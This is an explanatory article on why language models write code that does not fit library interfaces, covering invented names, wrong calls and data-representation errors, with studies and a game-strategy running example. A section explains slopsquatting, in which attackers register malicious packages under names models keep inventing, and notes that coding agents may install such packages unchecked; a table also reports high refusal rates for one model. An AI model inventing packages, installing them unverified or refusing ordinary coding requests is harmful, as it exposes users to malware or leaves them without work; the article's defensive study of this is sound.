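# Why language models write code that does not fit a library's interface, and how far stating the interface in the prompt helps

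## What a library interface is and how generated code can fail to match it

A software library is a collection of ready-made code that other programs can use. A programmer who needs to draw a chart or read a PDF file seldom writes that code from scratch. Instead, the program calls a function in a library, and the function returns a result. The library's interface, or API (application programming interface), specifies each function's name, the inputs it needs, and the form of the result it returns. People can use a library for years without reading the code inside it, but a program that departs from the interface by a single letter usually fails.

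Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, now write a lot of code that uses libraries, and some of that code does not fit those libraries' interfaces. An obvious remedy is to describe the interface in the prompt, the text the user gives the model. Whether this helps depends a lot on the kind of mismatch.

### The parts of an interface

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) point out in *Unreliable in Practice* that most earlier research on errors in generated code covers only Python, so the terms used here come from Python.

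A function is a named piece of code that does one job and usually returns a value. Its signature gives its name and its parameters, which are the inputs it accepts. The value that a program supplies for a parameter is called an argument. The Python documentation's *Glossary* has the example `sum_two_numbers(a: int, b: int) -> int`, a function that takes two whole numbers (`int`, for integer), `a` and `b`, and returns a whole number. An object bundles data with the functions that work on it. Each piece of data is called an attribute and each function a method. Code refers to both with a dot, so `o.a` means the attribute `a` of the object `o`. Before a program can use a library, it needs an import, a line such as `import math` that makes the library's contents available.

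Every value also has a type, such as whole number, text or true/false, which limits what code can do with it. In Python, `2 + 2` gives 4, but `'2' + 2` stops the program because the quotation marks make the first 2 text.

Data representation is broader than type. It is the library author's choice of how to record a fact. A library could store "this player cooperated" as the letter C, the number 1 or the value `True`. Any of these works as long as the library and the code that calls it use the same one.

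### A running example

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play a repeated public goods game. In each round, every player either contributes to a common pot (cooperates) or keeps the money (defects). The pot grows by a fixed factor and all players share it equally. With six players and a factor of 2, everyone earns 2 if all cooperate and 1 if nobody does. If three cooperate, they earn 1 each and the three defectors earn 2 each.

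A model first describes a strategy in words and then turns it into Python. The current version of the study uses Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. A February 2026 version included older open models. Two of them, Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b, could not turn some of their own descriptions into working code in a reasonable number of tries.

In every round the game program passes the strategy an object called `history`, which has four attributes:

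- `my_actions`: the player's own past choices, `True` for each round in which it cooperated and `False` for the others
- `my_payoffs`: the player's own past earnings
- `opponent_cooperators`: for each past round, how many opponents cooperated
- `round_number`: how many rounds the players have completed, and therefore 0 in the first round

The strategy also receives a short description of the game, with the number of players, the number of rounds and the growth factor. It must return `Action.C` to cooperate or `Action.D` to defect. For a game with four players, a correct strategy can be as short as this:

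```python
def __call__(self, history):
    if history.round_number == 0:
        return Action.C
    cooperated = history.opponent_cooperators[-1]
    return Action.C if cooperated >= 2 else Action.D
```

The first line gives the function the name Python requires here and names its inputs (`self` is the strategy object). The strategy cooperates in the first round because there are no earlier rounds to consult. After that, it uses `[-1]` to get the last entry in the list of counts, and cooperates if at least two of the three opponents cooperated in the previous round.

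Even this small interface is easy to get wrong. It numbers rounds from 0, not from 1 as people do. The count of cooperators excludes the player itself, so a strategy that uses the group total has to add its own choice. The history records cooperation as `True`, but the strategy must return `Action.C`.

A language model writes such a program one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Trott's *How a model got its weights* explains that training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, in ways that should improve its prediction of tokens. Whatever the weights retain about libraries and programming is the model's parametric knowledge. The model combines this knowledge with the prompt and the code so far to compute how probable each possible next token is. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the step.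 *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) describes the result as typically the most probable code under the patterns the model has learned.

Suppose a model has written `history.` and needs an attribute name next. It generates a likely continuation without looking the name up in the library. Listing the four attributes in the prompt makes their names likely continuations. Without that list, the likely names come from game programs in the training data, where `opponent_actions` may be an ordinary name.

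### Four kinds of failure

An *invented name* is a package, method, attribute or parameter that generated code uses but that does not exist in the library. Researchers call this an API hallucination. A *wrong call* is a call to a real function with wrong arguments, in the wrong order or without a required earlier step. A *representation error* is code that assumes the wrong type, shape, key, unit or encoding for data it receives from the library. A *slip* is a missing import, a typo or a syntax error in code that otherwise uses the interface correctly.

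| Failure | Example in a game strategy | What is wrong | What Python does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | `history.opponent_actions[-1]` | `history` has no such attribute | Stops with an `AttributeError` |
| Wrong call | `random.random(0.7)` | The function is real but takes no argument; a 70% chance is `random.random() < 0.7` | Stops with a `TypeError` |
| Representation error | `history.opponent_cooperators[-1] >= 0.5` | The code treats a count of opponents as a share | Carries on, and the strategy cooperates if even one opponent did |
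| Slip | `random.random() < 0.7` with no `import random` above it | The call is right but the import is missing | Stops with a `NameError` |

In a logic error, by contrast, the code uses the interface correctly but carries out a bad plan. In the February version of their study, Willis and colleagues found that GPT 5 Mini did very badly at a related game in larger groups, partly because some of its strategies assumed that players would follow a schedule, such as even-numbered players cooperating in even rounds. The prompt had ruled out such schedules, since the players cannot communicate and the others would not know about them. A fuller description of the `history` object would not have fixed these strategies.

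Readers can't always identify a representation error from the code alone; sometimes they also need the description of the strategy. For example, the line with `>= 0.5` in the table is a representation error if the author wanted half of the opponents to cooperate, but it is correct, though clumsy, if one cooperator was enough.

Researchers have also classified these errors in other ways. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what an observer sees: code that Python cannot parse, code that crashes, code that runs but does not do its task, and code with security or quality problems. One of its subcategories covers both missing imports and incorrect parameters, so it groups some slips with some wrong calls. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme by Tian and colleagues that distinguishes mapping,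 naming, resource and logic hallucinations.

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) classifies failures most mechanically, counting those of seven models by the type of error Python reported. This requires little judgement, but one error type can have several causes. Python raises an `AttributeError` both when a model invents a method and when it calls a real list method on a value that turns out to be a number. Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The fourfold division groups failures by cause because remedies act on causes. For example, listing valid attribute names in the prompt may well prevent an invented name, but there is no particular reason for it to prevent a forgotten import.

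### Errors before and during running

Python checks the syntax of a whole file before running it. The Python tutorial's chapter *Errors and Exceptions* distinguishes the syntax errors found at this stage, such as a missing colon, from exceptions, which occur only when the program executes a faulty line. Nearly all invented names, wrong calls and missing imports cause exceptions, as do the representation errors that produce an error message.

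The error can take a long time to appear. Suppose a strategy has a special rule for the final round, and only that rule uses an invented attribute. Games in the February version of the study lasted 20 rounds by default, so the strategy would play 19 rounds without trouble and crash in the twentieth. A tester who ran only the first five rounds would see nothing wrong.

Python programmers can write the expected types into their code, as the glossary's `sum_two_numbers` does, but Python does not enforce these type hints. Separate programs called static type checkers use them to look for mistakes without running the code.

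In a compiled language such as Java, a compiler translates the code before it can run and does much of this checking in the process. Every variable and expression in Java has a type known when the code is compiled, according to the language specification in Oracle's *Chapter 4. Types, Values, and Variables*. In a Java version of the game, the compiler would therefore reject `opponent_actions` before the game could run, even in a rule for the final round. It would accept the comparison of a count with 0.5, which is also legal in Java.

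Nogueira and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much a compiler catches. They collected 86,726 failing programs written in four compiled languages by seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and the newer GPT-oss:120b. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 compiled but failed while running. Rust, which has unusually strict checks, accounts for much of the compilation failures' total; in Java, more programs failed while running (8,279) than failed to compile (6,996). The tasks came from programming contests, which mostly need little beyond a language's standard library, so the numbers are better evidence about compilers than about library interfaces. The study left out Python because a mistake such as an undeclared variable would count as a compilation error in Java but a runtime error in Python.

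### Why "it runs" is weaker than "it is correct"

Code is correct if it meets the specification of its task. If it runs, that shows only that no line the program reached raised an error. For example, a strategy that cooperates only if at least half of its opponents cooperated in the last round should defect if one of three did. With the count-as-share mistake, the strategy treats the count of 1 as a share and cooperates, and it does so in every such round without an error message. To find a silent failure like this, someone has to run the strategy on a known history and compare its answer with the right one.

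Defensive code can hide a mismatch with the interface that would otherwise raise an error. Willis and colleagues print, as representative, a cooperative strategy by GPT-5.4 Mini that reads the number of players with `getattr(game_description, 'n_players', 0)`, which returns 0 if the attribute does not exist. The attribute does exist, so the precaution is harmless here. If the model had invented the name, the program would have set its threshold for cooperation at one player instead of half the group. The strategy starts by cooperating and counts itself, so it would have met that threshold in every round and cooperated unconditionally, with no error message.

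Willis and colleagues tested the generated programs, deleted those that failed and had the model write new ones. They did not correct faulty logic, because they wanted to observe what the models do. That suits their purpose, but a silent representation error would probably pass the same tests and then look like a strategic choice.

Asking the model again is not a reliable check either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examines silent failures by coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run code and revise their work over many steps. When a model failed silently on a task, its five wrong patches were nearly identical, and GPT-5 and Llama 4 failed on heavily overlapping sets of tasks. These failures came from misreading the problem report, not a library, but agreement between several attempts is still weak evidence that any of them is right.

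### Ways of stating an interface in a prompt

A prompt can contain anything from a bare name to the whole library:

- A library name. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, asked GPT-5.2 for a program that uses LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, to answer questions about a PDF file. The prompt named the framework and described none of its interface. Three of the import lines in the answer did not match the current version.
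- A version number. This settles which interface the user means but contains none of it, so it can help only as far as the model learned that version in training.
- A signature. It supplies exact names, parameters and often types. From the information that `round_number` is a whole number, however, nobody can tell whether the first round is 0 or 1.
- Full documentation, which explains in words what the values mean. In the experiments of *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), the prompt combined the documentation with a description of what had recently changed in the library.
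- Worked examples. The five-line strategy above demonstrates the zero, the `[-1]` and the form of the answer. It gives no hint that `my_payoffs` exists.
- The source code. The game's own code computes `round_number` as the length of `my_actions`, which is 0 before anyone has played. The answer is exact, but the model has to work it out, and the source of a large library may run to far more text than a prompt can hold.

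These forms are easy to combine. The few lines of Python in which Willis and colleagues show the `history` object give the attribute names, their types and the source of `round_number`. They also include one comment, "True for cooperation", without which a reader would have to guess what the true/false values mean.

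## Invented methods, attributes, parameters and packages

`opponent_actions` is an easy case, because the game's `history` object has no attribute of that name. Other names are harder to judge, because they exist in an older version of the library or in a different library, or differ from a real name by one letter. Here a name counts as invented if generated code uses it as part of a library's interface but the version the program runs with does not provide it. A package counts as invented if it is missing from the registry, the public collection from which programmers install packages (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). Both definitions apply whether the model made the name up, reproduced it from elsewhere or copied a false name from the user's prompt.

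### Borderline cases

Until version 2.0, the data-analysis library pandas had a method `DataFrame.append`, which added rows to a table. Code that calls it works with pandas 1.5 but crashes with 2.0, so the name counts as invented for a user of 2.0, even though the method once existed. A deprecated name does not count as invented, because it still works even though the library's maintainers advise against it.

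A name that exists only in another library still counts as invented. *PackMonitor* (2026), a proposal for blocking invented packages during generation, applies the same rule to packages, counting both names that exist nowhere and names from a different ecosystem, such as a JavaScript package in a Python program.

Misspellings are harder to classify. `history.round_numbr` is plainly a misspelling of `round_number`, so it is a slip. `history.current_round` counts as invented because it is a different name for the same thing. Python reports the same error for both. The distinction matters less for packages, because an installer fetches whatever package has the exact name it is given.

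If a model recommends a real package that doesn't do what the user needs, the package name is not invented, although the methods the code calls on it may well be. A Python package can also have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programmers install the image library `Pillow` but import it as `PIL`, so the line `from Pillow import Image` fails because it uses an invented import name, even though the package exists.

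### A natural guess in the running example

Suppose a model plans a strategy for the public goods game that punishes repeat offenders: defect if any one opponent has defected twice in a row. As an illustration, it might write this:

```python
for actions in history.opponent_actions:
    if actions[-2:] == [Action.D, Action.D]:
        return Action.D
return Action.C
```

The loop goes through the opponents one by one and looks at the last two actions of each.

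Nothing in the interface can replace `opponent_actions` here. The interface offers only `opponent_cooperators`, one number per round. Willis and colleagues now explain in their prompt that the players are anonymous and that each learns how many opponents cooperated "but not which ones". If two of three opponents cooperated in each of the last two rounds, the same opponent may have defected both times, or two different ones may have. The model therefore has to change the strategy itself, for instance to one that defects whenever at least one opponent defected in each of the last two rounds.

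The guess is still natural, because Axelrod, an older Python library for such games, offers this kind of record. Axelrod runs tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A strategy can read its opponent's past moves, since with only one opponent there is no anonymity to protect. The documentation page *Writing the new strategy* uses the example of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, read from `opponent.history[-1]`.

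An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), used this library. In it, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet devised prisoner's dilemma strategies, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into Python. A model trained on many Axelrod strategies will tend to produce something similar after `history.`. The prompt in the February 2026 version of the group study could only have strengthened that tendency, since it stated that all players can observe each other's past actions and payoffs.

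### From whole packages to single parameters

Invention can happen at any level of an interface. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *DELULU*, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) published in May 2026, give examples of each:

| Level | Invented name in code | What does exist |
|---|---|---|
| Package | `import tensorflowx` | TensorFlow, a machine-learning library |
| Import | `from sklearn.neural import DeepClassifier` | The package `sklearn`, which has a module `neural_network` but no `neural` |
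| Method | `df.remove_nulls()` on a pandas table | `df.dropna()`, which removes rows with missing values |
| Parameter | `column('service', sa.String, nullable=False)` | The function `column`, without a parameter `nullable` |

The parameter example comes from SQLAlchemy, a database library that also has a capitalized `Column`, which does accept `nullable`. The benchmark groups packages and imports into one type. It also has a type for undefined variables, which don't count as invented names here because they are missing from the program itself.

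The levels can be hard to distinguish. One of the paper's examples of an invented method replaces `route(...)` with `endpoint(...)`. But the error printed beside it is that `endpoint()` received an unexpected parameter, so the method evidently exists and the parameter is the invented part.

Erfanian and colleagues built the benchmark by removing pieces of code from real GitHub files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a false version of each piece that differed from the real one in a single name. Four models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-4.7) judged both versions, and the researchers kept mainly the pairs that had misled at least one of them. They did this three times, each time searching for more code like the code the models had misjudged. They then ran both versions of every file, and required the real one to work and the false one to stop with the error expected for its type. Finally,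 three software engineers reviewed the remaining pairs, rejecting 6 and editing 207. The finished set has 1,951 pairs in seven programming languages.

Eight models then had to tell the real version in each pair from the false one by reading alone. A pair counted as solved only if the model accepted the real version and rejected the false one. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 92.1% of the pairs, GPT-5.2-Codex 88.2%, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 85.8%, GPT-5.4 82.8%, and the much older GPT-4o-mini 52.3%. The best model did worst on imports (83.4%) and better on parameters (91.1%) and methods (94.6%). Imports were hardest for five of the eight models in Erfanian and colleagues' table, although their text says they were hardest for all eight. Imports may be harder because the surrounding code often gives clues about a method or parameter, while nothing in a file shows whether a module exists.

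The benchmark contains hard cases by design, so these rates do not indicate how well models spot everyday mistakes. The comparison between companies is also shaky. Three of the four models that helped select the pairs were GPT models, and one of them, GPT-5.2-Codex, was later one of the eight models tested. The selection therefore favours pairs that mislead GPT models, which may make Claude look better by comparison. Both companies have since released stronger models.

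Erfanian and colleagues also had eleven open models from 2023 and 2024 fill the gaps themselves. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, produced code that ran in 84.5% of 950 distinct gaps. A completion can fail for many reasons, so the other 15.5% is not the rate of invention. Only about 1% of this model's completions were closer to the planted false version than to the real code, though a model may invent a different name from the planted one.

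### How often models name packages that do not exist

Researchers have measured invented packages on a larger scale than invented methods, attributes or parameters, partly because they can look up millions of package names in a registry. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models that were among the best at writing code in January 2024. Three were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and the rest were open models such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. For the other half, Llama 2 70B turned descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks. The models produced 576,000 answers in Python and JavaScript.

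Import lines give module names, which may differ from package names, so they don't show for certain which packages a program needs. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took package names from install commands in the answers, asked each model which packages its code required, and also asked it which packages the original task required. They then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

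Of the 2.23 million package names the models produced, 440,445 (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist. These included 205,474 different names. The OpenAI models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Package hallucination rates depend a lot on how researchers count. In an August 2026 example from *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), treating standard library modules as missing packages raised the average rate of eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. These modules need no installation, so a program that uses them is correct even if the package registry does not list them.

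Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the Spracklen prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry, and repeated the check the next day. A name counted as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it, even if somebody registered one later.

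| Model | Share of named packages that did not exist | Share of answers with at least one such package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by the first measure and first by the second, mostly because of its refusals. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an answer without usable code cannot contain an invented package. "Refusal" is a slightly harsh word, since some Stack Overflow questions do not call for code. Churilov ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. Among answers with usable code, its rate of invented packages works out at about 3.1%, the third highest of the five models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the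 lowest at 2.4%.

The five models' rates are within 1.4 percentage points of each other. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with open weights, is close to the commercial models, whereas open models were far behind in 2024. The best rate has barely changed, from 3.59% in 2024 to 3.63% in 2026. The comparison between years is rough because Churilov took names from import lines and install commands and did not ask the models to list packages. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

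All five models invented more packages on the tasks written by Llama than on the Stack Overflow questions, and more in Python than in JavaScript. In 2024, models had invented more in JavaScript.

Churilov's results replace those in earlier versions of the study, which gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. The largest correction was to stop counting correct import names as invented packages when they differ from the name in the registry, as with Pillow, which is imported as PIL.

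These results do not show that the problem has shrunk for every model in use. The eight models in the August study include very small ones, and the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, named 100,896 packages, of which 48,330 did not exist. However, a coding agent that looks up packages before using them could do much better than the five models Churilov tested, which had no such help.

### How attackers can use an invented package

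An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore question a popular model, note which missing packages it keeps naming, and register malicious code under those names for free, which security researchers call slopsquatting. When the model later gives one of those names to someone else, that person's installer finds and downloads the malicious package.

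The attack is more attractive if several models invent the same name. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented. Of these, 54 differ from a registered package's name by a single character, but five models from four companies are unlikely to make the same typing error by chance. Outsiders cannot register all 104, because the registries reserve or block some of them.

Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 had been registered as real packages about six months later. At least one carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names as a precaution. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed for malware before the test.

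Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake for most of that time. Names on the list were not registered noticeably more often than the others, but the study was too small to detect anything except a large effect.

### Whether invented names are the least harmful mistake

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he thinks people worry too much about invented names, because an invented method causes an error as soon as the code runs. The user can fix it or paste the error message back into the model, and coding agents do this on their own. A false statement in ordinary prose causes no such error. Willison worries more about mistakes that neither the compiler nor the running program reports. In his view, the only defence against them is to test what the code does.

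Running code usually exposes invented methods, attributes and parameters, because most of them cause an error. In the Delulu results, Claude 4.5 Opus was the best of eight models at detecting false versions by reading, but it still accepted about 6% of them. Running them exposes every one, because Erfanian and colleagues kept only inventions that cause an error. Outside that dataset, running the code can miss an invention if the test never reaches the line or if defensive code hides the missing name.

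A hasty repair can also introduce a bug. Suppose a model writes tit for tat for the group game and cooperates if `history.opponent_actions[-1]` is true. Python raises an error because the attribute does not exist, so the model replaces it with the nearest real name, `opponent_cooperators`. This attribute holds counts, and Python treats every number except 0 as true. The code now runs without an error, but the strategy cooperates whenever at least one opponent did.

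Invented packages differ because responding to the error can be dangerous, although Willison includes invented libraries in the argument. When a program imports a package that is not installed, Python stops with an error, and the usual remedy is to install the package. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and no harm is done. If an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds, and as Spracklen and colleagues note, installing a Python or JavaScript package can run the attacker's code. The error then goes away. By the definition used here, the name is no longer invented, because it belongs to a real package, though not the one the generated code was meant to use. A check that the name is in the registry would pass it.

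About 1% of invented names were registered within six months, and few of those are known to be malicious, so most invented packages lead to nothing worse than a failed installation. Willison's advice to prefer well-established libraries probably lowers the risk further. But running the code to test it doesn't protect against a malicious package, which can do harm as soon as it is installed. Someone has to check who published the package before installing it, and a coding agent that fixes its own errors may install it before anyone has checked.

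## Real functions called wrongly and wrong assumptions about data

Even when every name in a program exists, the program can still fail to fit its library. It may contain a wrong call or a representation error in how it handles the library's data, and checking that the names exist catches neither of these.

### How a call can be wrong

The simplest wrong calls have too few or too many arguments, and Python raises a `TypeError` for these. Arguments in the wrong order are harder to catch. `pow(2, 3)` computes 2 to the power of 3, which is 8, and `pow(3, 2)` gives 9. Both calls are legal, so a program that swaps the two numbers runs without an error.

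Other calls fail because the program has not yet done something they depend on. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a program must call `fit`, which trains a model on data, before it calls `predict`. A call to `predict` with the right name and arguments can still fail because no earlier line called `fit`. The function's signature doesn't show this requirement, since it covers only the function's inputs and output.

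Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, collected thousands of such mistakes and labelled them by hand. They took 3,000 Python and 3,000 Java snippets from public GitHub files, each containing a library call. In one test they hid the method name and had a model fill it in. In the other they cut the code off after the opening parenthesis and had the model supply the arguments. They tested StarCoder-7B, an open model from 2023, and a 2024 version of GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant based on GPT-4. The models saw the surrounding code but no documentation.

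The researchers could not run the snippets, because they did not have the rest of each program. Instead they compared the models' 24,000 completions with what the human programmers had written, and two of them sorted the completions that differed. They report 3,892 misuses of methods and 2,560 of parameters, although their separate method counts for Java and Python add up to 3,932. They distinguish four types:

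| Type in the study | What goes wrong | Example | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The function is real but does a different job | `np.abs` where the code needs the length of a vector | On the border between a wrong call and a logic error |
| Hallucination | The method or argument does not exist | `setCubic` where the code needs `checkIntervalContains` | Mostly invented names |
| Missing item | A required argument or method is absent | `setPrivateDataDirectorySuffix` without `appContext` | Wrong call |
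| Redundancy | The code has an extra argument or call | `initialize()` after `loadNow()`, which already initializes | Wrong call |

In the first example, a function searches for the point farthest from a reference point. A point 3 units to the right and 4 units down is at a distance of 5. But `np.abs` only removes the minus signs, so it turns (3, −4) into (3, 4) instead of 5.

The hallucination type is broader than "invented name" as used here. One of its examples is a wrong name for a list of menu titles, which belongs to the app under development and not to any library. The shares below therefore probably overstate how often the models invented part of a library. They are percentages of the completions that differed from the human code:

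| Task and model | Intent | Hallucination | Missing item | Redundancy | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python methods, StarCoder | 30.4 | 40.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| Python methods, Copilot | 25.0 | 33.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 27.3 |
| Java methods, StarCoder | 27.0 | 34.6 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.9 |
| Java methods, Copilot | 22.0 | 29.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 24.5 |
| Python arguments, StarCoder | 7.4 | 31.3 | 26.5 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
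| Python arguments, Copilot | 6.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| Java arguments, StarCoder | 5.5 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 8.2 | 28.0 |
| Java arguments, Copilot | 4.0 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 35.0 |

Hallucination is the most common type of misuse in every row but one of the eight, Copilot's Python arguments, where missing items are most common. For both models, missing and redundant items together outnumber hallucinations in Python arguments. When the models had to name the method, they mostly invented one or chose one that did the wrong job. The test design explains part of this difference, since a model that is given the method's name cannot invent it.

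These percentages are easy to misread as error rates. Copilot's Python arguments matched the human's in 1,956 of 3,000 cases, so 1,044 differed. If 29% of those lacked a required item, that is about 10% of all the calls. The labels are also less certain than the near-perfect agreement between the two annotators suggests. The annotation took 200 hours, or less than two minutes per misuse, and the code came from a great many libraries and could not be run. Python functions often have optional parameters, and in two minutes it can't always have been clear whether a missing argument was required.

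Copilot did better than StarCoder in Java, but in Python its method names matched the human's less often (1,911 times against StarCoder's 2,268). Zhuo and colleagues write in one place that Copilot did better on every measure and in another that it made more errors in Python. Both models are old now, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of wrong calls models make than of how often current models make them.

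### Asking a second model to repair the call

Zhuo and colleagues also built a repair method called Dr.Fix, short for Detect-reason-Fix, which splits the work into several prompts. A model first looks for a misuse and either assigns it to one of the four types or answers that there is no issue. It then explains step by step why the call is wrong and proposes a correction. The prompts define the four types and include examples, but they contain no library documentation, and the method never runs the code.

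The researchers tried this on about a tenth of the labelled misuses with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and GPT-4o. They compared it with a single prompt that had the model both find and fix the misuse. A repair counted as an exact match if it had the same structure as the human's original code.

| Misuses repaired by GPT-4o | Exact matches, single prompt | Exact matches, Dr.Fix without the four types | Exact matches, full Dr.Fix |
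|---|---|---|---|
| Java methods | 52% | 92% | 96% |
| Java arguments | 26% | 84% | 88% |
| Python methods | 31% | 66% | 71% |
| Python arguments | 11% | 34% | 38% |

The other two models improved by similar amounts or more. Qwen's exact matches for Java methods rose from 24% to 96%. That gain of 72 percentage points is much larger than the maximum of 40 given in the paper's abstract. The largest gain on BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for how much the wording of two texts overlaps, was 38.4 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from splitting the task into steps. Telling the model about the four types added only 4 to 6 points.

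Exact matches can understate or overstate how well Dr.Fix repairs code. A correction that works but differs from the original counts as a failure. But the snippets come from public GitHub files, which the repairing models may have seen in training. If so, a match could come partly from memory, and Dr.Fix would do worse on private code or a new library.

A more practical problem is that Dr.Fix also changes correct code. When the researchers added 100 correct snippets, Dr.Fix left 84% of them alone with GPT-4o, 67% with Qwen and only 46% with Llama. Suppose a project has 1,000 library calls and 50 of them are wrong. At GPT-4o's rate, Dr.Fix would change about 152 of the 950 correct calls, three times the number of wrong ones. Someone would have to check each of these changes against the library.

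### Wrong types, containers and units

In a representation error, the names and the call can all be right. Suppose a strategy in the public goods game should cooperate with a probability of 70%, and ends like this:

```python
return random.choices([Action.C, Action.D], [0.7, 0.3])
```

`random.choices` exists and its arguments are correct here, but it always returns a list, even when the caller wants only one item. The strategy therefore returns `[Action.C]` where the game expects `Action.C`. Adding `[0]` to the end of the line fixes this by selecting the first item in the list.

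Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct or Interact?*, found several errors of this sort when they had GPT-3.5 adapt existing code to a new setting. They used 410 methods from 100 Python classes. For each method, GPT-3.5 first wrote a general version from the method's name and description alone, as a stand-in for code that a programmer might copy from the web. It then tried to adapt this version to the class. Its first attempt at this passed the tests in 52% of cases, compared with 67% when it wrote the method from scratch with the same information about the class.

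The researchers examined 200 of the methods and found 202 defects. The largest group, 76, had faulty logic. In another 45 GPT-3.5 had misused the surrounding code or data, sometimes by inventing a method but often by mistaking what a value contained:

- A puzzle class has a method `get_possible_moves`, which returns moves. GPT-3.5 treated each of them as the position that results from the move.
- A shopping cart is a list of dictionaries, one per product. (A dictionary in Python stores values under named keys, such as `price`.) To count the different products, GPT-3.5 converted the list into a set, a collection without duplicates. A set cannot hold dictionaries. The correct code first takes the product's name out of each one.
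- A database of books has a column called `available`. GPT-3.5 wrote `status = 'borrowed'`, so the query failed.

All three mistakes cause an error message, but a wrong unit usually doesn't. One method had to compute the area of a slice of a circle, and its input was described only as "angle of sector". For a radius of 10 and an angle of 90 degrees, the area is about 78.5. If the code treats the 90 as radians, the other common unit for angles, it returns 4,500, which is about 14 times the area of the whole circle. Python raises no error, because 90 is a valid number in either unit. Similarly, a request to "calculate the discount" did not specify whether the answer should be a percentage, a rate or an amount of money.

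These last two are hard to blame on the model, because the description lacked the fact it needed. Zhang and colleagues count 11 defects that came from ambiguous words. They let GPT-3.5 ask up to three questions before writing the code, and also gave it a fuller account of the class. With experienced programmers answering, the defects from ambiguous words fell from 11 to 3, and 159 of the 202 defects disappeared. The answers took 96 hours of human work, which is a lot for clarifying details such as whether an angle is in degrees.

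GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the classes came from a benchmark, not from published libraries, but the study still shows where wrong assumptions come from. The five attempts at each method produced 712 instances of the defects. Of these, 527 (74%) were already in the general version, and GPT-3.5 left them in place. A programmer who pastes in code from another project and asks a model to adapt it runs the same risk, because the old code assumes the old project's data formats.

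### Missing keys in ParShift

Newer models made representation errors even when the prompt described the interface. Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries*, tested 17 models on two little-known research libraries. One, ParShift, analyses who speaks after whom in a conversation. The task was to read several conversation files and return the proportion of speaker changes in each that ParShift classifies as "Turn Usurping". The prompt included the library's docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside the code. Each model had six tries.

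GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 succeeded every time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Codestral each succeeded four times out of six, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large each succeeded twice. The other nine models, including Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, never succeeded. All nine were smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computers.

Of the 102 programs, 59 crashed, 52 of them because they misused ParShift. Most of the 52 stopped with a `KeyError`, which means the code looked up a key that did not exist. The code had called the library's functions and got data back, but the data was not in the form the code relied on. To take a made-up example, `results['proportion']` fails if the library stores that value under another key or arranges the data differently.

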